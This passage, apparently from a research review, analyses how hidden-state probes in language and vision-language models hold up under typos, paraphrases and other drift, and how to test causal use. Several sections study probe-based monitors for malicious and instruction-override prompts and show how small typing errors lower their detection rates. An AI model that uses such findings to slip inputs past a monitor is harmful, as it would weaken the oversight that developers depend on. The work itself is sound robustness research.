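They first measured how far the hidden states moved in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using 100 text prompts of 100 to 300 words. They replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, using only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. The hidden state at the affected token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with no clear trend across layers. About ten tokens later, the rotation was below 15% of its original size in Llama, and it decayed in the same way in the other two models.

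A large rotation at the typo is expected because the model receives a different token there. For a probe that reads the last token of the user's message, the movement at that token matters more. In Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end turned the last token's hidden state by 4.7 degrees, a missing space by 3.4, and a full stop in place of a question mark by 7.9. The last-token states for different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average. These measurements show that the rotation of 43 to 56 degrees occurs at the typo, not at the end of the message, where the discussion in *Latent Undertow* places it. The two positions can be close together in a short prompt. Misspelling "France" in a one-line question about its capital turned the last token's state by 44 degrees.

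David and colleagues collected 168,440 harmless and malicious prompts from 29 public datasets. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful help, scams, and text designed to override a model's instructions. They trained a linear probe on the layer 31 hidden state of the last token in the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, then froze the probe and tested it on prompts with several typing errors near the end. The errors were misspelt words, a misplaced capital and altered punctuation, and they changed an average of 3.3 characters per prompt.

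| Measure | Clean prompts | Prompts with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Malicious prompts detected at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious prompts detected at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The AUC is almost unchanged, while the detection rate at 1% false alarms falls by 12 percentage points. This can happen because the AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and rates up to 1% are only a hundredth of that range. If the probe lost 12 points at every false-alarm rate up to 1% and nothing elsewhere, the AUC would fall by just 0.0012. A monitor that checks every message has to operate at these low rates, because most messages are harmless and even a 5% false-alarm rate would flag many of them.

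The figures are easier to reconcile as error rates. An AUC of 0.998 means the probe ranks a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one 0.2% of the time. With typing errors, this happens 0.75% of the time, almost four times as often. At a 1% false-alarm rate, typing errors raise the share of malicious prompts the probe misses from 2.6% to 14.6%, more than fivefold.

A new threshold would not restore the old performance. David and colleagues appear to take the 85.4% from the curve for misspelt prompts, at the point where 1% of misspelt harmless prompts raise an alarm, so the figure already allows for a new threshold. If the errors had lowered every score by the same amount, this figure would not have dropped, so they must have pushed the scores of some malicious prompts below those of harmless ones.

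The tested models usually responded to misspelt prompts much as they did to clean ones. David and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare 594 pairs of responses to clean and misspelt prompts. In 94.6% of pairs, it judged that the tested models had treated both prompts as the same request. For errors near the end of the prompt, it rated 82 to 96% of the responses as equivalent, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The probe result therefore mostly concerns prompts that would have received an equivalent response without the errors. These comparisons used a separate set of prompts, so they do not show whether the probe's new mistakes occurred on prompts whose responses stayed the same.

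The composition of the datasets may have made the probe more fragile. Apparently only seven of the 29 contained both harmless and malicious prompts, so in most cases a prompt's label could be predicted from its source. A probe can then achieve a high AUC partly by recognising the style of each source, and typing errors change that style. When David and colleagues trained five types of probe on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typing errors. On the seven mixed datasets, the linear probe detected only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%. New kinds of prompts are therefore a bigger problem for this probe than typing errors.

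### Remedies for typing errors

Reading more than one token helps a probe most when the errors are in one place. David and colleagues compared probes that read different parts of the message, first with errors near its end and then with a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell, measured at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Every second word misspelt |
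|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, average over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention-weighted average over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens in the whole message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Using a more powerful classifier did not help the way reading more tokens did. A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe.

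When every second word contained a typo, the neural network that averaged over all tokens did worst, because about half the words in its average were misspelt. Probes that can weight some tokens more than others held up better. But this test is less like ordinary typing, and responses to the clean and misspelt prompts were equivalent in only 50 to 76% of pairs, so the typos sometimes changed the model's behaviour as well as the probe's score.

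David and colleagues added random combinations of typing errors to the single-token probe's training prompts, retrained the probe, and tested it on the fixed combination from the main experiment. At a 1% false alarm rate, it detected 93.8% of the malicious prompts with errors, up from 85.4%, and it did as well as before on clean prompts. The errors still lowered its detection rate by 3.7 points. This approach requires developers to anticipate the kinds of errors users will make.

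The most successful remedy for this probe was to read the hidden state at a later token. Since the effect of a typo fades within a few tokens, David and colleagues append a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and train the probe on the last token of that text. They then discard the added text and let the model answer the original message. Because the model can reuse its stored intermediate results for the message, this added less than 4 milliseconds with one request at a time.

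With the added text, the probe detected 99.3% of malicious prompts without typing errors and 98.7% with errors near the end, a loss of only 0.6 points. Without the added text, it had detected 97.4% of the error-free prompts, so the text helps even when there are no errors. The extra tokens may give the model more opportunity to gather information from the whole message. On datasets that the probe had not seen in training, the added text raised detection only from 38.9% to 47.2%, so it does little to solve the larger problem of detecting malicious prompts in new datasets.

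These remedies might not work for images. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes hundreds of image tokens at once, which is more like a typo in every second word than a single typo near the end. Reading the state later may then help less, because the change is not confined to one place in the input. David and colleagues suggest studying image noise in future work.

### Two conflicting results on paraphrases

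*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the sharpest fall. Zolfaghari made two versions of each of five language models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, training one further on correct answers and the other on plausible but wrong ones. Both were trained with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A linear probe then classified hidden states by which version had produced them.

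On TruthfulQA questions, the AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model. Zolfaghari then froze the probes and tested them on 106 questions at each of three levels of rewording: replacing words, restructuring sentences, and translating the questions into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. With so few questions, the standard error is roughly 0.04, so many of these values are hard to distinguish from chance.

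The probes transferred well to MMLU, which has entirely different questions. The AUC there was above 0.99 for four of the models and 0.91 for the smallest. This is evidence against Zolfaghari's conclusion that the probe direction depends heavily on the wording of the training questions, because such a direction should have failed on MMLU too. The degree of rewording also made almost no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.587 with replaced words, 0.593 with restructured sentences and 0.579 after translation.

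A different set of adapters would explain this pattern better. Zolfaghari acknowledges that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have been configured differently from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. As a control, Zolfaghari had also trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these apart with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. So a probe can distinguish almost any two adapters by the traces they leave. If the paraphrase test used new adapters, there would be no particular reason to expect a frozen probe trained on the old pair to work, even with the original wording.

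Zolfaghari argues that the traces are mostly separate from the honesty signal, because the direction that distinguishes the two random versions has an average cosine below 0.05 with the direction that distinguishes the honest and dishonest ones. However, each pair of adapters probably has its own distinguishing direction, so the honesty direction could still contain such traces despite the low cosine. Measuring how much the wording matters would require running the original questions through the same adapters as the paraphrases and comparing the AUCs.

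Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found much milder effects. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B a sentence and a question about it, such as whether it was true or what language it was in. They trained a linear probe to predict the model's own answer from the hidden state for the sentence alone. Their main measure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the probe always matches the model's most likely answer.

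The prompts for the question about truth differed in their instruction and permitted answers (true or false, valid or invalid, yes or no). In the middle layers, the F1 score was 0.93 or 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 to 0.92 for Gemma. The wording made a larger difference in Gemma's earlier layers. The prompts for the question about language gave the instruction in English, Italian, Spanish or Chinese. Llama scored 0.98 with the English instruction and between 0.90 and 0.97 with the translations. Gemma's scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.65.

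The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they tested different things:

| | Zolfaghari | Valer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | Which fine-tuned version produced the state | The model's own answer about a sentence |
| What changes | The question whose hidden states the probe reads | The instruction, which is absent when the state is read |
| Probe | Frozen | A new probe for each instruction |
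| Layer with the main results | 1 to 3 in four models, 23 in the fifth | 16 in Llama, 13 in Gemma |
| Result | AUC falls from at least 0.9997 to 0.52–0.59 | F1 for truth varies by 0.02 at most |

Valer and colleagues vary the instruction but keep the sentence the same, so the probe's input is an identical hidden state each time, and only the answers it has to predict can change. The result shows that one hidden state contains enough information to predict the model's answers to several versions of a question, but not that a truth probe would still work if the sentence itself were paraphrased.

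The studies also differ in their probes' training data. Valer and colleagues fit a new probe to the answers for each instruction, so each probe can adapt to its instruction. Zolfaghari's probe had to work on rewordings absent from its training data, and possibly on new adapters as well.

The layer a probe reads probably matters less. Zolfaghari's best probe for the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, read layer 23 of 24, and its AUC on paraphrases was between 0.54 and 0.56. That is as low as for the best probes of four other models, which read layers 1 to 3, where hidden states still depend strongly on the individual words and probes might be more sensitive to rewording.

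## Whether the movement matters to the answer: interventions and prediction

Wani and colleagues measured how far hidden states move when an image changes, but did not test whether that movement affects the answer. Researchers can test this by altering a hidden state directly and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also check whether hidden states predict which answers are wrong or unstable, but this does not test cause, since a hidden state may predict an unstable answer only because the question is hard or the margin is small.

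### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. The S3E steering check pushed states along a computed direction, whereas patching inserts states that the model itself produced for a real input. The researchers behind *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* proceed as follows:

1. They choose two images for which the same question has different answers, such as a circle to the left of a star and a circle to the right of it. They keep the pair only if the model answers both correctly.
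2. They run the model on the second image and save its hidden states.
3. They run the model on the first image, but at a chosen layer they replace the states of one group of tokens with the saved ones. The group is the image tokens, the question's tokens or the last prompt token.
4. They let the model finish and see which of the two answers it gives.

If the model now gives the second image's answer, the copied states must have caused the change, because everything else in the run stayed the same. The researchers also measure partial effects with a restoration score:

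restoration = (P_patched − P_first) / (P_second − P_first)

The three P values are the probabilities of the second image's answer in the patched run, the normal run on the first image, and the normal run on the second image. If they are 47%, 2% and 92%, the restoration score is 0.5.

The study does not control for margin beyond requiring both normal answers to be correct. This matters less for patching than for prediction, because each pair is its own control. A small margin makes an answer easier to overturn, so it can change the size of the effect, but it cannot produce an effect when the copied states are irrelevant.

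### Two routes from the image to the answer

The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B and three tasks: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object is relative to another (relations), and saying where an object is in the picture (localization). The researchers ran each task on simple drawn shapes and on more natural images.

The researchers distinguish two routes by which relevant image information can reach the last prompt token. On the direct route, the last token gets it from the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question's tokens first take in the information, and the last token gets it from them. To find out which route the model used, the researchers replaced the states of the question's tokens at every layer with those from the second image and left the image tokens unchanged. The question's tokens and the image tokens then supported different answers, so the model's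 answer showed which route it had used.

For drawn shapes, recognition always followed the image tokens, while relations followed the question's tokens in 98% of pairs. Localization varied with the kind of picture, following the image tokens for drawn shapes but the question's tokens in about 90% of pairs with natural images.

The researchers then reworded the questions and repeated the test. They describe four additional paraphrases per task but list only three for each task except recognition in natural images, for which they list one. The table gives the share of answers that followed the image tokens.

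| Task and images | Original wording | Different words | Instruction | Opening with "Looking at the image" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, drawn shapes | 2.0% | 3.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| Relations, natural images | 7.1% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| Localization, drawn shapes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Localization, natural images | 10.2% | 6.5% | 16.3% | 11.0% |
| Recognition, drawn shapes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
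| Recognition, natural images | 96.7% | – | – | 95.1% |

The dominant route never changed, but its share of the answers varied. The largest shift occurred when "Where is the circle in relation to the star?" became an instruction to state the circle's position. Out of 200 pairs, the number whose answers followed the image tokens rose from about 4 to 27, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The same rewording slightly lowered the share of such answers for natural images, so instructions do not consistently favour one route. The small difference for recognition in natural images is a single pair out of 61.

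The choice of model could matter more than the wording. With the original question about drawn shapes, the share for relations was 2.0% in the 4B model, 20.5% in the 8B model and 0% in the 32B model.

Switching from open answers to multiple choice had a clearer effect on recognition. With an open question, replacing the states of the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the same replacement in the middle layers often changed which object the model named. The researchers report this result as curves without percentages. Accuracy was nearly the same in both formats, so the change of route does not reflect a difference in difficulty. The route may change because the listed options give the model additional tokens at which to compare each candidate with the picture. For relations and localization, listing the options changed the strength of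 the effects but not the dominant route.

### What a stable route says about drift

These results show that rewording a question usually leaves the model's overall method intact, but not that the hidden states stay the same or that any change in them is harmless. Both runs in each patching test used the same wording with different images. The hidden states could therefore have differed greatly between wordings without affecting the test result, as long as the model still read the answer from the same group of tokens.

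One could test directly whether drift affects the answer by patching hidden states between an input and its perturbed copy. If shifting a photograph changes the answer, one could copy the image tokens' states from the shifted run into the original run, one layer at a time, to see which layers reproduce the change. If the shift leaves the answer the same, the patch's effect on the margin would show whether the drift matters. The tokens of paraphrases often do not line up, but one could still patch the last prompt token.

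### Information the model holds but does not use

A second experiment in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* is relevant to probes. The researchers gave the model an image of random noise and replaced the question tokens' hidden states at every layer with those from a run with the real image. The model then named the object correctly for all of the drawn shapes and 82% of the natural images.

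The question's tokens therefore contain enough information to identify the object, but the model doesn't normally rely on them to answer an open recognition question. A probe trained on those tokens might identify the object very accurately, yet changing the information the probe uses wouldn't change the model's answer.

Blocking attention can mislead for the same reason. When the researchers stopped the last token of Qwen3-VL-4B from attending to the image tokens, average accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task and rose on some. Recognition did not suffer either, although patching had shown that it normally uses this direct route, so the model evidently switched to the other route. Abhinandan and colleagues also blocked attention, so their earlier results show which connections the model can do without, but not necessarily which ones it normally uses.

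The two methods are harder to reconcile for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Patching suggested that this model also recognises drawn shapes by the direct route. Yet blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image cut its accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image, while blocking the direct route lowered it by only half a percentage point. Blocking may have put the question's tokens into an unusual state that disrupted the rest of the computation. If not, the direct route matters less in this model than patching suggests.

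The noise experiment also shows that whether an answer counts as unchanged depends on how it is measured. For the position of drawn shapes, the correct side always scored highest among the four permitted answers, both with noise and with the real picture. But the model's most likely next word changed in more than half of the cases. It was "center" in 184 of 400 cases with the real picture and in 399 with noise.

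### Is the movement orderly or erratic?

If a paraphrase moves the hidden states for all images in the same way, one correction could undo the movement. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied how predictably changing the prompt moves hidden states, mostly with prompts that ask different questions. They tested three text-only models and three VLMs (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B).

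They recorded the last prompt token's state for every image under question A and again under question B. They then looked for a single rule f that turns the first state into the second for all images. They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before:

- a translation, which adds the same vector to every state
- a rigid map, which can also rotate or reflect the states and scale them all by one factor
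- an axis-scaled map, which can scale each rotated axis separately
- an affine map, which can mix the coordinates in any linear way
- a nonlinear map, in the form of a small neural network

They judged each rule on images that they had not used to fit it:

R² = 1 − Σ‖h_B − f(h_A)‖² / Σ‖h_B − h_A‖²

A value of 0 means the rule predicts the new state no better than the old state does, and 1 means a perfect prediction.

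Translation explained the largest share of the change, especially in the early layers, and affine maps added the next largest. The result for translation makes the shared shift suggested earlier for the dog-breed probe more plausible. For a probe with a single score, such a shift would leave the AUC unchanged but could put a fixed threshold in the wrong place.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether these movements affect the answer. They ran the model with question A, replaced the last prompt token's state at one layer with the state a rule predicted for question B, and let the model write its answer. In one example, they gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B photographs with "What is 2+2?" as question A, while question B asked how many people were in the photograph. With the translation rule, the model wrote "two" for six of seven example images, regardless of how many people they showed. With a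 rigid map, its answers began to vary with the image, including "zero" for one and "five" for another. On average across the models and datasets, each more flexible rule brought the answers closer to those for question B.

This is causal evidence that moving the last prompt token's hidden state can change the answer. But a new question should change the answer, and these experiments did not record the margin, so they do not show how much a benign perturbation matters.

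### What the paraphrase test can detect

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested whether the rules also work across paraphrases in one VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using 1,920 pictures in different artistic styles. Question A asked what scene the picture showed, and question B, which had three paraphrases, asked for its artistic style. They fitted each rule from A to a paraphrase, then tested how well it predicted the states for the original wording of B.

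In the deeper layers, these rules worked nearly as well as those fitted directly on B, but they did worse in earlier layers. In the text-only model Llama3-8B, with questions about the emotion in a story, the rules from paraphrases worked nearly as well as the direct ones in all but the earliest layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte present both results as curves, without giving numbers. They conclude that LLaVA's earlier layers are more sensitive to exact wording.

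The early result may have a simpler explanation. Let μ_B and μ_B′ be the average states for question B and its paraphrase. A translation fitted on the paraphrase misses B's average by μ_B′ − μ_B, so with many images its R² falls by about

‖μ_B − μ_B′‖² / mean ‖h_B − h_A‖²

The denominator of R² is the change from one question to another. In early layers, this change is only roughly 0.01 to 1% of the states' squared length, compared with 10 to 100% in the last layers. Even a very small effect of wording can therefore lower R² noticeably in an early layer.

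The test is also poorly suited to separating orderly from erratic drift. If a paraphrase moved each picture's state in its own unpredictable direction, these movements would nearly cancel out in the average over about 1,500 training pictures, and the fitted translation would hardly change. The test would still give a high score because it compares the prediction only with the states for the original wording, not with those for the paraphrase. More flexible maps would pick up some of this movement but would also average out much of it.

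The result therefore suggests that paraphrases have a similar average effect in the deeper layers, as they would if the drift were orderly. It does not show that the drift for any single picture is predictable. To test that, one could fit a map from the hidden states for the paraphrase to those for the original question, then measure the difference that remains on new pictures. If a constant shift removed most of the difference, a monitor could correct for it by subtracting one vector. The difference that remained even after fitting a more flexible map would be the best estimate of erratic drift.

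### Predicting correct answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, show why cause and prediction need separate tests. When they hid the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 in PaliGemma-3B, so the attended patches mattered to the answer. But predicting correct answers from whether the attention was focused or scattered worked no better than chance.

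Their set of tests, the VLM Reliability Probe, compares several ways to predict whether a model's answer is correct. The table shows the AUC of each on the hardest version of POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects.

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How focused the attention is | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
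| Lead of the correct answer over its closest rival | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The hidden-state probes did very well for two of the three models. On a yes-or-no question, the probability of the model's answer rises with the margin, so the two are effectively the same measure. Taken at face value, the table therefore suggests that the margin explains very little of the probes' success.

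The baseline figures are hard to believe, though. If the answer is a single word, agreement among ten samples is a noisy estimate of that word's probability. Agreement should not predict correctness much better than the probability itself, yet the table shows AUCs of about 0.8 for agreement and 0.54 for probability. The third row is also doubtful. It measures the lead of the *correct* answer, which at the last layer should be positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, so its AUC should be close to 1. Mann and colleagues may have measured this lead at an earlier layer, or scored a different token from the one that decided the model's answer. Until the baselines are explained, we cannot rule out from the table that margin accounts for much of the probes' success.

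A probe's score may also come partly from detecting which answer the model is about to give. Suppose half the correct answers are yes, and a model with 87% accuracy makes all its mistakes by wrongly answering yes. A probe that detected only the model's answer would then have an AUC of about 0.71, which is well below 0.95 but would be a more informative baseline than 0.5.

On other benchmarks, the probes had less of an advantage. They beat the probability of the answer in 7 of 12 combinations of model and task. For PaliGemma, the probability did better on general questions about photographs (0.892 against 0.795) and on questions about text in images (0.859 against 0.806). *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) uses the same set of tests and reports identical figures for attention, so it is not independent confirmation.

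Mann and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates a probe relies on play a causal role in the model's answers. In LLaVA-1.5, they switched off the five hidden-state coordinates that a probe relied on most, and accuracy fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, a net loss of four questions out of 200. Switching off five random coordinates had no effect. Switching off single coordinates made almost no difference, although one figure caption gives an average drop of about 30%. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, removing the ten most important coordinates or hundreds of random ones changed little. But Qwen2-VL started at only 55% accuracy in this test, compared with 87.4% on POPE, so it may have had little accuracy to lose. Mann and colleagues describe their probes as correlational.

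### Predicting stable answers

A model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a question, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. *Understanding Consistency Through Internal Representations in Large Vision-Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, examines whether a single run can predict how consistently a VLM will answer paraphrased or restyled versions of the same input. This would take much less compute than running every version.

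The abstract reports that both hidden states and output scores contain useful signals for predicting stability. The proposed explanation is that the hidden states of stable examples lie in familiar regions, while those of unstable examples deviate from them. However, unusual examples may also be harder, and the margin can be computed from the output scores. The abstract mentions no control for margin and does not report whether hidden states predict stability better than output scores do.

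Some evidence suggests that stability depends on more than the margin. Khan (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested VLMs without access to their internal states and found that consistency across similar questions ranks inputs differently from the model's confidence. The earlier results from Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the type of perturbation matters, since confidence was closely related to stability under image changes but only weakly related to stability under rephrasing. A predictor of stability under small image shifts might therefore mostly measure the margin, while a predictor of stability under paraphrasing would need other information.

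A good control would compare questions with nearly the same margin and test whether hidden states still separate stable answers from unstable ones. Another would add the hidden state to a predictor that already uses the margin and measure how much the predictions improve. The earlier finding that states move further when the answer changes also needs a control for margin, because a small margin makes the answer more likely to change for a movement of any given size.

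### Confidence from perturbed states

Khanmohammadi and colleagues combine intervention with prediction, but their method shows how hard it is to separate internal stability from margin. In four text-only models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they push the final hidden state in the direction that most rapidly lowers the probability of the chosen token, in five steps up to an L2 distance of 20. They record how the output changes and train a small classifier to predict whether the original answer was correct.

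On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the classifier had an AUC of 0.77 for the smallest model and 0.82 to 0.83 for the other three. The AUC of LitCab, an earlier method that learns a correction to the output scores, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The classifier's confidence scores also matched the actual rate of correct answers more closely.

The geometry of the last layer shows what the push can reveal. For a chosen token t, with p_o the probability of token o and w_o its weight vector, the push follows the direction

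Σ p_o (w_o − w_t)

where the sum runs over all other tokens. This direction depends only on the output probabilities and the model's fixed weights. When the final readout is linear, the scores after the push therefore follow entirely from the scores before it. If only two answers A and B are plausible, the distance needed to change the answer is

margin / ‖w_A − w_B‖

For a fixed pair of answers, the push is the margin in different units. With more candidates, the push also depends on how similar their weight vectors are, and the classifier can use the whole distribution of scores. But the classifier still gets little information about the hidden state that is not already in the output scores.

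Khanmohammadi and colleagues use margin as one of the classifier's inputs instead of controlling for it. The inputs also include the uncertainty of the original output and the distance needed to change the answer. In their feature analysis, the original uncertainty and the margin after the push are both among the important inputs. They do not compare their method with a classifier trained only on the original margin and uncertainty, which would show how much the push adds.

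When the answer is a single token, the change in margin between the original and the perturbed input captures the whole effect of the last layer's drift on the choice between the options, so studying benign perturbations does not require intervening on the last hidden state. Interventions are more useful at earlier layers, where the output scores alone cannot show which parts of the movement later layers will use.

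## What a probe result must show to support a claim

Researchers cite accurate probes to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a probe can decode a property, such as harmful intent, from the hidden states for a particular set of inputs. A developer who wants to use the probe as a monitor also needs it to work after harmless changes to the input. Researchers also cite probes as evidence about the model itself, claiming that it represents the property the same way regardless of wording, or that it uses the property to produce its answer.

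| Claim | What drift does to the claim | Test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property from these inputs | Nothing, if the test inputs resemble the training inputs | New items and a control task |
| The same probe works after harmless changes | Threatens it only through movement along the probe direction | A frozen probe with a fixed threshold |
| The model holds the property in one stable form | Threatens it if the difference between positive and negative examples changes | A probe trained on several kinds of change and tested on another |
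| The model uses the property | Neither supports nor refutes it | An intervention that removes or changes the property |

Claims lower in the table are more ambitious, but they do not always imply the ones above them. For example, a model could use a property even if it stores that property differently for each wording.

### Decodable, compared with what?

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes studies in which probes trained on models with random weights could still decode a fair amount of information. Some of a probe's success can therefore come from the input and the probe itself rather than from what the model learned.

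Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much the classifier contributes. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. They define selectivity as

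selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy on the real task but lowered its control score to 80.6%.

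Later work questioned what the control score measures. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked highly selective by other tests still scored 74.5% on the control task. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the answers to a random task. If a state encodes which word it belongs to, it already contains much of what the probe needs for the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. This length reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as how well the probe finally predicts them.

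Control tasks are also hard to apply to whole prompts, as Belinkov points out for sentences. Hewitt and Liang's control task works because the words it labels recur in the test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the control as random labels assigned to inputs. If the inputs are whole prompts, no probe can predict the random label of one it has never seen, so every probe would score at chance on new prompts and the comparison would be uninformative.

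*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a better example to follow for prompts. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning succeeds. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

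One could test a probe of harmful intent by shuffling the labels within each source dataset. If most sources contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, as in the typing-error study by David and colleagues, a probe that merely recognises the source will do almost as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Diagnosing a failure with frozen and retrained probes

A frozen and a retrained probe are more informative together than either is alone. There are four possible outcomes on perturbed inputs:

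- Both work. The drift missed the probe direction, or moved too little along it to matter.
- Only the frozen probe fails. The information has moved: it is still readable, but along another direction or with another threshold.
- Both fail. The information has become harder to read, or is gone.
- Only the retrained probe fails. The training went wrong, because retraining could have arrived at the frozen probe's weights.

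In this example with invented numbers, hidden states have two coordinates. Harmful requests average (1, 0) and harmless ones (−1, 0), and individual requests scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The frozen probe flags every request whose first coordinate is above zero. Four perturbations move the averages without changing the scatter.

| Invented perturbation | Distance moved | Frozen AUC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Retrained AUC |
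|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Adds 3 to the second coordinate | 3.0 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Adds 1 to the first coordinate | 1.0 | 0.998 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 0.998 |
| Moves the averages to (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1.4 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.998 |
| Moves the averages to (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.611 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 0.611 |

The smallest drift removes most of the information, even though the largest does no harm. Adding 1 to the first coordinate leaves both AUCs unchanged, but the frozen probe then flags half of all harmless requests at its original threshold. A test of the frozen probe therefore has to check the threshold as well as AUC.

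The diagnosis can still be wrong. If only the frozen probe fails, the content may not have moved. The perturbation may instead have removed a cue that the probe partly relied on, such as writing style. If both probes fail, a better probe might still recover the content.

### Testing for one stable form

A retrained probe cannot test this claim, because it adapts to each wording. In the example, its AUC stays as high when the information switches from one coordinate to the other.

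Even a single probe that works on two wordings is weak evidence. In the example, a probe that adds the two coordinates has an AUC of 0.977 both before and after the switch. With thousands of coordinates, a probe could combine many directions in the same way. The probe in the example would still fail if another paraphrase put the information on a third coordinate. A better test is to train a probe on several kinds of rewording and apply it to a kind that was not in its training data.

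One can also subtract the average state for negative examples from the average for positive examples, separately for each wording. The difference is (2, 0) for the original requests and stays (2, 0) when every state shifts by the same amount. It becomes (0, 2) when the information switches coordinates, and (0.2, 0) when the two groups move closer to each other. If the difference keeps its direction and length across many kinds of rewording, there is a fairly strong case that the model represents the information in a stable form. The positive and negative examples should be closely matched, or the difference will also reflect their topics and style.

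A frozen probe's failure does not rule out a stable form either. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a state that contains the same property twice, h = (y, y). If a rewording reverses only the second copy, a probe that reads the first copy still works, but one that reads the second is always wrong, even though both did equally well on the original inputs. Training several probes on different samples would help show whether the failure is specific to one of them.

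### Testing whether the model uses the property

In a review of probing, Belinkov calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation, because researchers train the two separately. One study in the review trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so the models did not need the property for their task, but probes could still learn to predict it.

One way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove the property and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the directions it used from the hidden state, and repeated both steps until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted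 words.

"Amnesic Probing" removes a property from a model's hidden states and uses two controls to interpret any loss in performance. One removes the same number of random directions, because any large change to a hidden state does some damage. The other gives the removed property back to the model as an explicit label and retrains the output step. If performance recovers, the missing property was probably responsible for the loss.

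A probe of BERT could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common label. Removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal, though six properties are too few for a firm conclusion.

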